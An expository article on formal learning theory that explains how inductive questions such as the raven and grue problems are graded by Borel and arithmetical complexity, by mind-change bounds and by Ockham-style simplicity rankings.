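# How Formal Learning Theory Grades Inductive Problems by Borel and Arithmetical Complexity

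## What an inductive problem is and how it is graded

Formal learning theory is a branch of logic and the philosophy of science that makes the problem of induction precise. An inquirer has a question about the world and receives observations one after another without end. The field studies whether any way of drawing conclusions from those observations is sure to reach the right answer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the cognitive scientist Mark Gold founded the field in the 1960s. Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, later showed that the difficulty of such questions matches a scale that mathematicians had built for other purposes. On that scale, a set ranks higher the more layers of "there is" and "for all" its definition needs.

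Formal learning theory is a normative theory of how an inquirer ought to proceed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002). Its classical form contains no probabilities. The name can mislead because psychologists use "learning theory" for the empirical study of how people and animals learn, and many computer scientists use it for a statistical theory of generalisations that are probably approximately correct.

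### Ravens, data streams and learners

The usual first example is the question whether all ravens are black. An ornithologist examines ravens one after another and writes B for each black one and N for any other. If she continued forever, she would produce an infinite sequence of letters, which learning theorists call a data stream. At any point she has only a finite initial part of it.

In this theory, a hypothesis is the set of data streams on which a claim is true. "All ravens are black" is the set whose only member is BBBB…, and "some raven is not black" is the set of all other streams. Every claim therefore becomes a claim about what the ornithologist will observe. If a white raven hides in a forest for ever, it never appears in the data, so an ornithologist who concludes that all ravens are black counts as right. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*,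 deal with this by assuming in effect that any such bird turns up in the data sooner or later.

The background assumptions are the set of data streams that the inquirer takes to be possible. In the plain version of the raven problem she rules nothing out, so the set contains every infinite sequence of Bs and Ns. An inquirer who knows more has a smaller set, which may make her question easier. Every grade below is relative to this set.

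A learner, or method, is a function that takes a finite data sequence and returns either a conjecture or "no opinion yet". Because the function is defined on all finite sequences, it determines what the ornithologist would conclude even from data she will never see. The definition does not specify how she arrives at her conjecture, and Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, stresses that it leaves open whether to "conjecture" a hypothesis is to believe it, to accept it or merely to entertain it.

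Two ornithologists observe ravens one at a time to find out whether all ravens are black. If the first is black, the bold ornithologist concludes that all are, and keeps that answer until a nonblack raven appears, when she switches permanently. The sceptic asserts only what the data strictly imply. If a nonblack raven appears, both end up with the right answer. If the stream is BBBB…, the bold ornithologist is right from the start, but the sceptic never reaches an answer. Learning theorists call the bold method reliable because it settles on the truth on every stream. The sceptic's method fails on only one of uncountably many streams, but that is enough to make it unreliable.

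The bold ornithologist accepts the sceptic's premise that the next raven could be white, however many black ones she has seen. She is sure that her conjectures will settle on the truth, but she is never sure that they have already done so. William James had this situation in mind when he wrote that "no bell tolls" at the moment science finds the right answer.

### Refutable and verifiable

A finite data sequence entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true on every possible stream that begins with that sequence. A hypothesis is verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite initial part of the stream entails it. It is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite initial part of the stream entails its negation.

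"All ravens are black" is refutable. Any stream on which it is false has an N at some position n, and every stream with the same first n letters has that N too, so the first n observations prove the claim false. The claim is not verifiable. It is true only on the stream BBBB…, and for any n, some stream begins with n Bs followed by an N, so no finite number of black birds entails that all are black. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable. When it is true, the first N proves it, but when it is false, the data are an endless run of Bs, and no finite part of that run proves it false.

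Sextus Empiricus argued in the second century that whoever infers a universal claim from particulars has either reviewed only some of them, so that an unseen one may contradict the claim, or must review them all, which is impossible. Schulte and Juhl point out that his argument has exactly the structure of the raven tree. The definitions add the asymmetry between proving and disproving, and they are more precise than the word "falsifiable". Karl Popper required a scientific hypothesis to be capable of conflicting with possible observations. The hypothesis "the first raven is black and some later raven is not" meets this condition, because a white first raven would contradict it. But on the stream BBBB… it is false and no finite amount of data ever shows that, so it is not refutable.

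Learning theorists call a hypothesis decidable with certainty if it is both verifiable and refutable. "The first raven is black" is an example. Background assumptions can make other hypotheses decidable with certainty too. Suppose the ornithologist knows that if a colony has any nonblack bird, one will appear among the first hundred she catches. If those hundred are all black, it follows that all the ravens are black. She can therefore decide the generalisation by the hundredth catch, whereas without this assumption she could only refute it.

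### Verifiable hypotheses are open sets

Any disjunction of verifiable hypotheses is verifiable, even an infinite one. If the disjunction is true on a stream, then some hypothesis in it is true on that stream. Since that hypothesis is verifiable, some finite part of the stream entails it, and so entails the disjunction.

Let H be the conjunction of finitely many verifiable hypotheses H1, …, Hk, and take a stream on which H is true. Each Hi is true on that stream, so the data entail Hi at some stage. At the largest of these stages, the data entail every Hi and hence H.

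The second argument works only for finite conjunctions, because an infinite set of stages may have no largest member. For each n, we can verify "raven number n is black" by looking at that raven. But the conjunction of all these claims is "all ravens are black", which is not verifiable.

The list is completed by two trivial cases. A claim that is true on every possible stream is verifiable, and so is a claim that is true on none, because there is no stream on which it would have to be verified. The properties on this list are the axioms for the open sets of a topological space. Topology studies nearness and limits without relying on distances, and here two streams are near each other when they share a long initial part. The basic open sets are the "fans", each of which contains all the possible streams that begin with a given finite sequence. A hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is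 a union of fans, namely the fans of the data sequences that entail it.

A closed set is the complement of an open one, so the refutable hypotheses are the closed sets. Schulte and Juhl reach the same result in another way. They define a limit point of H as a stream along which the data never refute H (whether or not H is true on it), and a closed set as one that contains all its limit points. The stream BBBB… is a limit point of "some raven is not black" but lies outside it, so that hypothesis is not refutable.

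Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, note that open sets are also read as verifiable hypotheses in the theory of programming languages, epistemology, statistics and modal logic. This reading lets the definitions apply beyond the raven example. For a physicist who measures a quantity ever more precisely, the open intervals around its true value can replace the fans, and any proof that uses only the axioms still holds.

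### The Borel hierarchy

Many questions are neither verifiable nor refutable, and the Borel hierarchy sorts them by how many steps it takes to build them from open sets.

At level one, Σ1 is the class of open sets and Π1 is the class of closed sets. At level two, a Σ2 set is a union of countably many closed sets, and a Π2 set is the complement of a Σ2 set, or equivalently an intersection of countably many open sets. At level three, a Σ3 set is a union of countably many Π2 sets, and a Π3 set is an intersection of countably many Σ2 sets. At every level n, Δn is the class of sets in both Σn and Πn, so Δ1 sets are both open and closed.

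Suppose the ornithologist weakens her generalisation to "only finitely many ravens are not black". No finite amount of data could prove or disprove this, but it is the union of the claims "at most 0 ravens are not black", "at most 1 raven is not black", and so on. Each of these is refutable, because observing more nonblack ravens than it allows disproves it. The weakened claim is therefore Σ2, and its negation, "infinitely many ravens are not black", is Π2.

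In a level-three example, her ravens come from infinitely many islands, and each observation records both colour and island. The hypothesis that some island supplies infinitely many nonblack ravens is a union, over the islands, of Π2 sets, so it is Σ3. Its negation, that every island supplies only finitely many nonblack ravens, is Π3.

Each level contains those beneath it. A closed set is trivially a countable union of closed sets. An open set is a union of fans, and there are only countably many fans if there are countably many possible observations. Each fan is closed as well as open, because finitely many observations are enough to determine whether a stream belongs to it. So Σ1 and Π1 both lie inside Σ2, and by taking complements, both lie inside Π2.

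An explicit construction of this kind gives only an upper bound. Even "At least one raven is black, or none is" has a Σ3 description, though it is true on every stream. Establishing a grade also requires showing that no simpler description exists. The strongest way to do so is to show that the hypothesis is complete for its class, which means that it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. A hypothesis H in Σ2 is complete for Σ2 if, for every Σ2 set A, some translation turns each stream x into a stream y, produces each finite part of y from some finite part of x, and puts y in H exactly when x is in A. Anyone who could settle H could then settle A by translating the data as they come in.

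### The arithmetical hierarchy, for learners that are programs

So far, the learner may be any function from data to conjectures, including one that no computer program can compute. To study learners that are programs, logicians use a finer scale, the arithmetical hierarchy, whose levels have the same names.

The arithmetical hierarchy starts from computable conditions, which a program can always correctly decide in finitely many steps, and hence after reading only finitely much of the data stream. A hypothesis is graded by the quantifiers over natural numbers ("there is", "for all") that must precede such a condition to express it. Three statements about ravens illustrate this grading.

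- "There is an n such that raven n is not black." One quantifier, "there is", makes this Σ1.
- "There is an m such that for all n greater than m, raven n is black." This is the claim that only finitely many ravens are not black. Two quantifiers, beginning with "there is", make it Σ2.
- "There is an island i such that for all m there is an n greater than m such that raven n is not black and comes from i." With three alternating quantifiers it is Σ3.

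Two neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can code a pair of numbers, so only alternations between "there is" and "for all" raise the level. Negation swaps the two throughout, so "all ravens are black" is Π1, as the negation of the Σ1 statement "some raven is not black".

A "there is" over numbers corresponds to a countable union and a "for all" to a countable intersection, so every set that is Σn in the arithmetical hierarchy is also Σn in the Borel hierarchy. The converse is false. Suppose each observation is a natural number that codes a computer program, and the hypothesis is that the first program observed will run for ever. A learner with unlimited computing power knows the answer after one observation, so the hypothesis is Δ1 in the Borel hierarchy. A computable learner can run the program and will notice if it stops, so the hypothesis is Π1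 in the arithmetical hierarchy. It is not Σ1, because if it were, a program could search for a proof that the observed program runs for ever while also waiting for it to stop. One of these would always succeed, which would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that.

A computable inquirer who has watched a program run for a million steps without stopping is in much the same position as an ornithologist who has seen a million black ravens. Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology* bases its approach on this parallel. It divides both formal and empirical questions into those that are decidable, those that are only verifiable or only refutable, and those that allow only convergence to the right answer. Kelly, Schulte and Juhl (1997), in *Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science*, call this a "unified perspective on inductive uncertainty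 and uncomputability". The two kinds of uncertainty still differ, because unlimited computing power would remove the doubt about the program but not the doubt about the ravens.

### Four standards of success

A learner can settle a question in several senses, and the question's grade determines which are possible. The definitions below of settling a question with certainty and in the limit come from Kelly and Schulte (1995), *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, where a learner testing a hypothesis H returns 1 for "true", 0 for "false", or a question mark.

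The strictest standard is decision by a deadline, which requires a number n, known in advance, such that the learner gives the correct verdict after n observations on every possible stream.

A learner verifies H with certainty if, on exactly the streams where H is true, its first output other than a question mark is 1. That 1 is final, so the inquirer can rely on it. A learner refutes H with certainty if, on exactly the streams where H is false, its first output other than a question mark is 0. A learner that does both decides H with certainty.

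In the limit, the learner may change its verdict, and nothing signals which change is the last. It verifies H in the limit if its verdicts eventually settle on 1 on exactly the streams where H is true. Where H is false, the verdicts may do anything except settle on 1, such as switch between 0 and 1 forever. The learner refutes H in the limit if its verdicts eventually settle on 0 on exactly the streams where H is false. It decides H in the limit if it does both.

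Under the weakest standard, the gradual one, the learner returns a degree of belief between 0 and 1. It verifies H gradually if these degrees converge to 1 exactly where H is true. That is, for any margin, however small, they eventually stay within that margin of 1, though they need never reach 1 or stop changing. The learner refutes H gradually if they converge to 0 exactly where H is false, and decides H gradually if it does both.

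Kelly's result is that each standard corresponds to a level:

| Standard | H can be verified | H can be refuted | H can be decided | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a deadline n | the first n observations fix the truth of H | the same | the same | immediate |
| With certainty | Σ1 | Π1 | Δ1 | open and closed sets, above |
| In the limit | Σ2 | Π2 | Δ2 | the case of finitely many exceptions |
| Gradually | Π3 | Σ3 | Δ2 | the case of coins and long-run frequencies |

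The table holds with Borel levels for learners of any kind and with arithmetical levels for computable learners. For computable learners, a program must also be able to compute the verdict in the deadline row. The Δ2 entry for decision in the limit, in the computable version, is what logicians call the limit lemma.

A learner that verifies H with certainty can return its final 1 only when the data entail H. Otherwise, H is false on some possible stream that begins with those data, and the learner is wrong on that stream. Once the data entail H, the learner can return 1 without risk of error.

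If only finitely many kinds of observation are possible, the inquirer rules out no data stream, and H is decidable with certainty, then H is decidable by a deadline fixed in advance. The finite data sequences that leave the truth of H open form a tree in which every point has finitely many branches. If the tree contained sequences of every length, it would contain an infinite path (König's lemma), and that path would be a data stream that never settles H, contrary to the assumption. So the tree has a longest sequence, and any sequence one observation longer settles H. Schulte and Juhl derive the same deadline from the compactness of the space of data streams. With infinitely many kinds of observation, there may be no such deadline. If the first observation is an arbitrary number n and H is the claim that the nth raven after it is black, the inquirer always reaches certainty, but no deadline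 fixed in advance is late enough for every n.

In the gradual row, verification goes with Π and refutation with Σ, the reverse of the rows above it, because of how convergence is defined. "The degrees of belief converge to 1" means "for every margin there is a stage such that at all later stages the belief is within the margin", which begins with "for all" and has three quantifiers. Decision falls back to Δ2 because, if a learner's degrees of belief converge to 1 when H is true and to 0 when H is false, rounding them at a half gives verdicts that decide H in the limit. Degrees of belief therefore let an inquirer verify or refute more hypotheses, but not decide more.

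### Where the theory came from

The idea that inquiry may reach the truth without certifying that it has goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce and James. Hans Reichenbach applied it mathematically to the long-run frequency of an event, arguing that if any method converges to the true frequency, so does the rule of conjecturing the frequency observed so far. In 1963 his student Putnam examined the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, whose formulas assign each hypothesis a degree of confirmation by the evidence. Putnam checked whether the degree for a true generalisation would, from some point on, stay above one half. In 1965 he developed the idea into a general account of questions that can be settled by trial and error.

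Gold arrived at the same notion independently. His 1965 paper on limiting recursion appeared in the same volume of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as Putnam's, and Kelly and Schulte credit the two men jointly with the theorem behind the computable version of the certainty and limit rows. Gold's 1967 paper applied the notion to a child working out a grammar from example sentences. This became the field's best-known problem, and most of the work over the next two decades was about languages.

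Kelly developed the topological form. He was presenting it by 1990, since *Notes on Hierarchies and Inductive Inference* (1990) reworks one of his discussions and credits him with most of its results. His 1993 paper "Learning Theory and Descriptive Set Theory" connected learning with the study of Borel sets, and his 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* set out the whole scheme, including the gradual standards.

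### Reliability as a standard for methods

Kelly's book also argues that an inductive method should be judged by whether it gets to the truth in every world that the inquirer's background assumptions allow. Carnap and many philosophers after him instead judge a method by whether its conclusions are reasonable responses to the evidence at the time. Genin (2018), in *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*, traces the standard Kelly defends, later called "logical reliability", from Reichenbach through Putnam.

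Grading inductive problems changes what counts as a justification. Kelly says most philosophers treat the uncertainty of induction as an argument for scepticism that they must defeat. He prefers an attitude common in theoretical computer science, where one justifies a procedure by proving that "no other method could do better". Nobody can verify the generalisation about ravens with certainty, so the bold ornithologist is not at fault for failing to do so. The question can be decided in the limit, and her method does that.

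The same attitude rules out a universal scientific method, as can be proved with the level-two raven question, which asks whether only finitely many ravens are not black. Pick any stream s with infinitely many Ns, and consider an inquirer who allows only s and the streams with finitely many Ns. She can answer correctly by saying "infinitely many" as long as the data agree with s, and "finitely many" from the first disagreement on. This works for every choice of s. But a single method that worked for all these inquirers would answer correctly on every stream, since each stream is allowed by at least one of them, and no method can do that (the proof is given with the case of finitely many exceptions). Good advice therefore has to depend on s, that is, on what the inquirer already assumes.

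A guarantee that depends on assumptions lapses if the actual stream is not among those the assumptions allow. Reliabilists accept this, and they can say exactly which assumptions a given method needs and whether weaker ones would suffice. By a Bayesian convergence theorem, an agent who updates her probabilities on the data approaches the truth on all streams except a set to which she gives probability zero. That set can be very large by other standards. *Pride and Probability* discusses an argument by the philosopher Gordon Belot that for some problems the streams on which the Bayesian succeeds form a topologically small set, even though she must give it probability one. The logical standard avoids this issue because it permits no exceptions within the background assumptions.

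Hume held that no argument from experience can justify induction without assuming what it sets out to prove. Genin reports that the philosopher Daniel Steel thinks formal learning theory answers him, because one can prove, with no empirical premise, that an inquirer must generalise beyond her data if she wants a reliable method. For example, the sceptical ornithologist who never concludes that all ravens are black will never reach the truth if they are. The proof is sound, but it establishes less than Hume's readers usually want, because it gives no reason to expect the next raven to be black and does not determine when to generalise. An ornithologist who insists that a white raven exists until she has seen a million black ones is reliable too. Carnap had already raised a version of this complaint against Reichenbach, pointing out that infinitely many rules share the same long-run guarantee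 but disagree about the sample at hand. Genin calls this the perennial criticism of the approach, and notes that a method can be reliable in the limit even if any finite number of dark ages interrupt science. Kelly, Schulte and others replied by keeping the demand for reliability and adding a second one, that the inquirer change her mind no more often than the problem requires.

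## Green or grue emeralds: counting changes of mind

The best-known application of this second demand is to a puzzle about emeralds that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman picked a time t and defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Until t arrives, anyone who has seen only green emeralds has seen only grue ones, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Yet the two generalisations disagree about every emerald examined from t on. Goodman asked whether we should conjecture "green" rather than "grue", and why.

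Calling "grue" artificial because its definition mentions a time does not help. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" artificial for the same reason.

### Three ways to project a colour

Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, turns the riddle into an inductive problem with infinitely many hypotheses. A gemmologist examines emeralds one at a time and writes G for green and B for blue. The hypothesis that all emeralds are green is true only on the stream GGGG…. The other hypotheses are grue(t), one for each critical time t, and each is also true on a single stream. For example, grue(4) is true only on GGGBBB…. For simplicity, t starts at 2, so the first emerald is always green. Under the background assumptions,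 one of these hypotheses is true.

"All emeralds are green" is refutable but not verifiable, like the claim about ravens. Grue(4) is decidable with certainty, because the first four emeralds always settle it. This depends on the gemmologist's background assumptions, which rule out streams that turn blue and later go back to green. Without that restriction, a blue emerald would not prove a grue hypothesis.

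The table shows three rules applied to the stream GGGBBB…. Under the natural rule, she conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald turns up. Under the always-grue rule, she always conjectures that the next emerald will be the first blue one. Under the grue-then-green rule, she starts with grue(3) and switches to the natural rule if that fails.

| Emeralds so far | Natural rule | Always-grue rule | Grue-then-green rule |
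|---|---|---|---|
| G | all green | grue(2) | grue(3) |
| GG | all green | grue(3) | grue(3) |
| GGG | all green | grue(4) | all green |
| GGGB | grue(4) | grue(4) | grue(4) |
| Mind changes on GGGBBB… | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mind changes on GGGG… | 0 | infinitely many | 1 |

The always-grue rule is unreliable because it never reaches the truth if all emeralds are green. On GGGBBB…, though, it reaches the truth one emerald sooner than the natural rule. The grue-then-green rule is reliable, so reliability alone gives no reason to prefer the natural rule to it. These two rules differ in the number of mind changes.

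Suppose that a reliable gemmologist conjectures a grue hypothesis when all emeralds so far have been green. If the emeralds stay green, she must eventually switch to "all green", or she would fail on GGGG…. If the next emerald is then blue, she must switch again, to the matching grue hypothesis. That makes two changes of mind, while the natural rule never needs more than one. No reliable gemmologist can guarantee zero, because she must say "all green" at some point if the emeralds stay green, and the next emerald may be blue. So a reliable gemmologist who wants the smallest guaranteed number of mind changes must not project "grue" from a sample of green emeralds. She may still say "no opinion yet", because by the usual convention making a first conjecture does not count as a change of mind, though withdrawing one does.

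The argument depends only on how the streams branch. GGGG… is the one stream from which others keep splitting off, at ever later times, whatever words describe the colours. The argument therefore still holds in the grue-bleen language, and it does not assume that grue hypotheses are unlikely or badly formed.

This advice depends on which streams are possible. Suppose there is a last critical time, say 100. Then the gemmologist can say "no opinion yet" until the hundredth emerald and never change her mind, so minimising mind changes gives her no reason to conjecture "all green" earlier. The advice can even favour grue. Suppose the possible streams are GGGG…, the stream for grue(10), and every stream that follows grue(10) for a while after the tenth emerald and then goes back to green for good. If she starts with "all green", a blue tenth emerald forces her to change to grue(10), and a later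 green one forces her to change again. If she starts with grue(10), she never needs more than one change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte and David Chart have both discussed versions of the riddle in which the method recommends grue.

### Between certainty and the limit

Counting mind changes also grades the hypotheses between those decidable with certainty and those decidable only in the limit. A hypothesis is decidable with n mind changes if some learner settles on the correct verdict on every stream after changing her verdict at most n times. With n = 0 this is decidability with certainty, because a learner who cannot change her verdict has to wait until the data entail it. Verifiable and refutable hypotheses need at most one change.

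Schulte and Juhl give an example that needs two changes of mind, the hypothesis that there are between one and three other intelligent life forms in the universe. A space mission searches exhaustively. Its crew can say "false" until they find a life form, "true" while they know of one, two or three, and "false" for good once they find a fourth. No strategy can guarantee fewer changes. If the crew find nothing, they must eventually say "false". One life form can then turn up, and after they have switched to "true", three more can turn up and force them back to "false".

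A learner can decide a hypothesis within some fixed finite number of mind changes exactly when the hypothesis is a finite Boolean combination of open sets, meaning it can be built from open sets with finitely many unions, intersections and complements.

Suppose first that H is built from the open sets U1, …, Um. The learner lists each Ui that the data entail and returns the verdict that would be right if the list never grew again. Each Ui joins the list at most once, so she changes her verdict at most m times. On every data stream the list eventually stops growing, and from then on her verdict is right.

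Suppose a learner decides H with finitely many changes, and let her start with "false", which adds at most one change. Let Ok be the set of streams on which she changes her verdict at least k times. Each Ok is open, because a change happens after finitely many observations. Her verdict is "true" after an odd number of changes, so H consists of the streams in O1 but not O2, those in O3 but not O4, and so on to the end of the list. Mathematicians call the resulting scale the difference hierarchy, because each H on it is a union of differences between nested open sets. In the space mission's case, O1 is "at least one life form", O2 is "at least four", and H is O1 without O2.

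### Bounds beyond the finite

For some questions, a learner cannot bound her changes of mind in advance but can do so once she has started seeing data. Luo and Schulte give an example in *Mind Change Efficient Learning*. The data are all the whole numbers from some unknown i upwards, in any order, and the learner has to find i. She conjectures the smallest number she has seen so far. If the first number is 5, she will change her mind at most five times. But the first number can be arbitrarily large, so she could not have set a finite bound before seeing it.

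The computer scientists Rūsiņš Freivalds and Carl Smith measured such cases in 1993 with ordinals, which continue counting past all the finite numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, … is ω. The learner has a counter set to an ordinal and must lower it each time she changes her mind. If it starts at ω, she has to replace ω with a finite number of her choice no later than her first change. If it starts at ω + 1, she can change her mind once before she has to choose a finite number. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so the learner eventually stops changing her mind.

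A counter therefore guarantees convergence. The converse is the learning form of the Hausdorff–Kuratowski theorem: if the inquirer rules out no stream, then every hypothesis that is decidable in the limit is decidable with some countable ordinal bound on changes of mind. Equivalently, the levels of the difference hierarchy, continued through the countable ordinals, together make up the Borel class Δ2. To prove the converse, suppose a learner decides H in the limit. Call one finite data sequence lower than another if it extends the other and she changes her mind somewhere in the added part. An endless descent would produce a stream on which she changes her mind infinitely often, which is impossible because she converges on every stream. Since there is no endless descent, each sequence can be assigned an ordinal so that lower sequences get smaller ordinals, and these ordinals are the readings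 of her counter.

The condition that she rules out no stream can be weakened (it is enough that the possible streams form a Π2 set), but it cannot be dropped. Suppose that the ornithologist knows that only finitely many ravens are not black, and asks whether the number of non-black ravens is even. If she answers from the count so far, she will eventually settle on the truth. But no ordinal bounds her changes of mind. Whatever she has seen, enough further black ravens will bring any reliable learner to the right answer for the present count, and then one white raven, followed by enough black ones, will make her reverse it. Since this can always happen again, an ordinal counter would have to fall forever, which is impossible. She would never settle on the stream that this produces, but it has infinitely many white ravens, so her assumptions exclude it.

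### Ranking hypotheses by elimination

To find out how many changes of mind a question requires, one can strip away its hypotheses in layers.

1. Give rank 0 to every verifiable hypothesis, and remove these from the list.
2. Treat the removed hypotheses as impossible. Give rank 1 to every hypothesis that has now become verifiable, and remove these too.
3. Go on with ranks 2, 3 and so on, until the list is empty or nothing more can go.

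Ranking the emerald hypotheses takes two rounds. Each grue(t) is verifiable, because a first blue emerald at t proves it, so all the grue hypotheses get rank 0. Once they are removed, only "all emeralds are green" remains, so any data entail it and it gets rank 1.

The question has a solution with at most n mind changes exactly if the procedure empties the list and no rank is higher than n. A hypothesis of rank 2, for example, always has a neighbour of rank 1 that still fits the data, however many observations have come in. After a learner settles on the rank-2 hypothesis, the stream can turn into one on which that neighbour is true, and then into one on which a neighbour of rank 0 is true, which forces two changes. Conversely, a learner who always conjectures the highest-ranked hypothesis that fits the data moves down at least one rank with every change, so n changes are enough. Luo and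 Schulte (2006) give the general version, with ordinals, for problems in which the learner has to identify a set from its members. Georg Cantor defined the rank in 1883 by repeatedly removing the isolated points of a set, and topologists call it accumulation order.

The procedure works only if the answers are fine enough. For the question about life forms, the answers "none", "one to three" and "four or more" get ranks 2, 1 and 0, which correctly gives two mind changes. If we merge "none" and "four or more" into a single answer "no", and call the remaining answer "yes", neither is verifiable and the procedure stops at the first step. The Stanford entry's first step is looser and requires only that some data sequence entail the hypothesis. On the merged answers it gives "no" rank 0 and "yes" rank 1, which implies one mind change when two are necessary.

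An Ockham theorem, named after Ockham's razor, says that preferring simple hypotheses is the efficient way to the truth. In the Stanford entry's version, simple means high-ranked. Leave aside learners who cling to a conjecture that the data have already refuted. Then a learner minimises mind changes exactly if she meets two conditions:

- every hypothesis she adopts is the uniquely simplest one that fits the data;
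- she gives it up only when an observation refutes it.

"Minimises" is meant here in Luo and Schulte's strict sense, which requires the gemmologist to need as few changes of mind as possible from every stage of the inquiry onward, not only from the beginning. Otherwise, a gemmologist who stayed silent until the first blue emerald appeared at time 4 could then conjecture grue(7), correct herself, and still be within her overall limit of one change.

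The theorem also applies to particle physics, where conservation laws, such as the conservation of electric charge, explain why some reactions never occur. Schulte studied a method that conjectures the laws which allow every reaction seen so far and forbid as many others as possible. When physicists observe a reaction that the current laws forbid, the method must drop at least one independent law, so with n known particles it needs at most n mind changes (n is about 200 in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles). It is the only method that achieves the minimum number of mind changes. From the reactions actually observed, it conjectures laws that make the same predictions as the physicists' own laws for charge, baryon number and the lepton numbers. A set of laws with higher rank (more independent laws) counts as simpler, because "simple" here means forbidding much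 and so being easy to refute.

### Which end of the ranking is simple

The Stanford entry ranks hypotheses in opposite directions in two places. In its definition of the ranks, simpler hypotheses rank higher. Later, when it compares the ranks with an ordering from Genin and Kelly's *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, simpler hypotheses rank lower.

The definition is right and the later sentence is a mistake. For Genin and Kelly, P is simpler than Q if the two are incompatible but, whenever P is true, no data will ever refute Q. "All ravens are black" is therefore simpler than "some raven is not black", and the elimination procedure gives them ranks 1 and 0. Luo and Schulte's results also support the definition. They prove that a proper subset of a set of numbers has a higher rank than the set itself, and that whenever a learner who is efficient in their sense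 conjectures a candidate that fits the data, she conjectures the highest-ranked one.

The two orderings differ, however, in the emerald example. On Genin and Kelly's definition, "all green" is not simpler than grue(4), because if all emeralds are green, the fourth one refutes grue(4). It is simpler only than the whole disjunction "the emeralds turn blue at some time". This affects which reply to Goodman their theory supports.

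### The objection from the short run

Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach, made the same complaint as Carnap, that a guarantee about the long run does not rule out any conjecture someone might make today. A gemmologist can predict a blue emerald after every green one for as long as she likes and still be reliable, provided she eventually stops. Salmon concluded that means-ends reasoning must take norms of rationality from elsewhere, such as Bayesian probability.

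Schulte replies by giving the inquirer further goals. The goal of few changes of mind alone limits the gemmologist to "all green" or silence when every emerald in the sample is green. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, takes the same approach to theories in general, after dismissing the textbook defences of Ockham's razor as "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". He compares the inquirer to a traveller who can reach the destination by the highway or by back roads, which have more turns. The comparison does not depend on the truth being simple.

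Simplicity comes in because we want to avoid detours, and convergence alone would not require it. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) shows that whenever a learner can guarantee that she will eventually stop making prediction errors, she can do so by following a fixed order of preference over finite bodies of evidence. But that order need not track simplicity or keep revisions few.

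Changes of mind may not be bad enough to support this argument, since an inquirer who drops one false theory for another loses nothing true. Genin and Kelly therefore count only regressive changes, in which she abandons a true hypothesis for a false one. The case for avoiding these is stronger and goes back to Plato's *Meno*, where true opinions are worth little until something ties them down. Consider an ornithologist who says "some raven is not black" after seeing only black ones. If the ravens go on being black, she must eventually switch to "all ravens are black". If a white one then appears, she returns to her first hypothesis, which was true when she gave it up. The bold ornithologist of the raven problem never does this. Genin and Kelly prove that any learner who avoids such cycles, and whose conjectures always fit the data, follows Ockham's razor in their sense.

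For the emeralds, though, this better-motivated standard is too weak. The grue-then-green rule takes the gemmologist from grue(3) to "all green" to grue(4) without returning to a hypothesis she had left. Its conjectures also satisfy Genin and Kelly's razor, since each of them is refutable. The problem has the structure of the raven problem only if the question is the coarser one of whether the emeralds ever turn blue, and then she may not answer "yes" before she has seen a blue emerald. A full answer to Goodman has to assume that moves between two false theories are also worth avoiding, and that rules should be judged by their worst case. On the stream for grue(3), the gemmologist never changes her mind if she follows the grue-then-green rule and changes it once if she follows the natural rule, so if she had some reason to expect grue(3), she could sensibly prefer the grue-then-green rule.

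Even the strong standard determines only which hypothesis to conjecture, not when to conjecture it. A gemmologist who keeps silent for the first million green emeralds and then says "all green" also changes her mind at most once. Another of Schulte's goals, fast convergence, settles the timing. On GGGG… the silent gemmologist reaches the truth a million emeralds late, and she doesn't reach it earlier on any other stream than someone who follows the natural rule. She should therefore generalise from the first emerald. The analysis doesn't require a larger sample, because the observations here are certain and each one either refutes a hypothesis or is consistent with it. Sample size begins to matter with statistical hypotheses, where the counterpart of a regressive mind change is a drop in the chance of giving the right answer as the data grow.

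## Finitely many exceptions: what can be settled in the limit

The gemmologist needs at most one change of mind because a single blue emerald refutes "all emeralds are green". No single observation can refute a generalisation that allows any finite number of exceptions. Suppose an ornithologist examines swans one at a time, writes W for a white swan and B for a black one, and wants to test the hypothesis F that only finitely many swans are black. This is the level-two raven question with swans, and no finite data sequence proves or refutes F. The rule used for ravens and emeralds was to keep a bold conjecture until an observation refutes it. That rule fails here because, if she starts with F and then sees only black swans, she can count each one as another exception and never give F up.

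### Why verifiable in the limit means Σ2

F, the hypothesis that only finitely many swans are black, is Σ2 because it is the union, over all n, of the refutable claims "at most n swans are black". By Kelly's theorem, the hypotheses verifiable in the limit are exactly the Σ2 ones, that is, the countable unions of closed sets.

To prove that every such union is verifiable in the limit, let H be the union of the closed sets C1, C2, C3, …. The learner works down the list. After each observation, she checks whether the data are consistent with the current set. If they are, she returns 1. If not, she returns 0 and moves on to the next set.

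If H is true on the stream, let Ck be the first claim on the list that is true there. The claims before Ck are false and closed, so the data eventually refute each of them. The learner therefore reaches Ck after finitely many observations, never leaves it, and returns 1 from then on. If H is false, every claim on the list is false, so she never stops moving, returns 0 infinitely often, and does not settle on 1.

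For the swans, this learner moves on exactly when a black swan appears, so she returns 0 after each black swan and 1 after each white one. This rule verifies F in the limit. On WBWBWB… she alternates between 1 and 0 forever, which the definition allows because F is false there.

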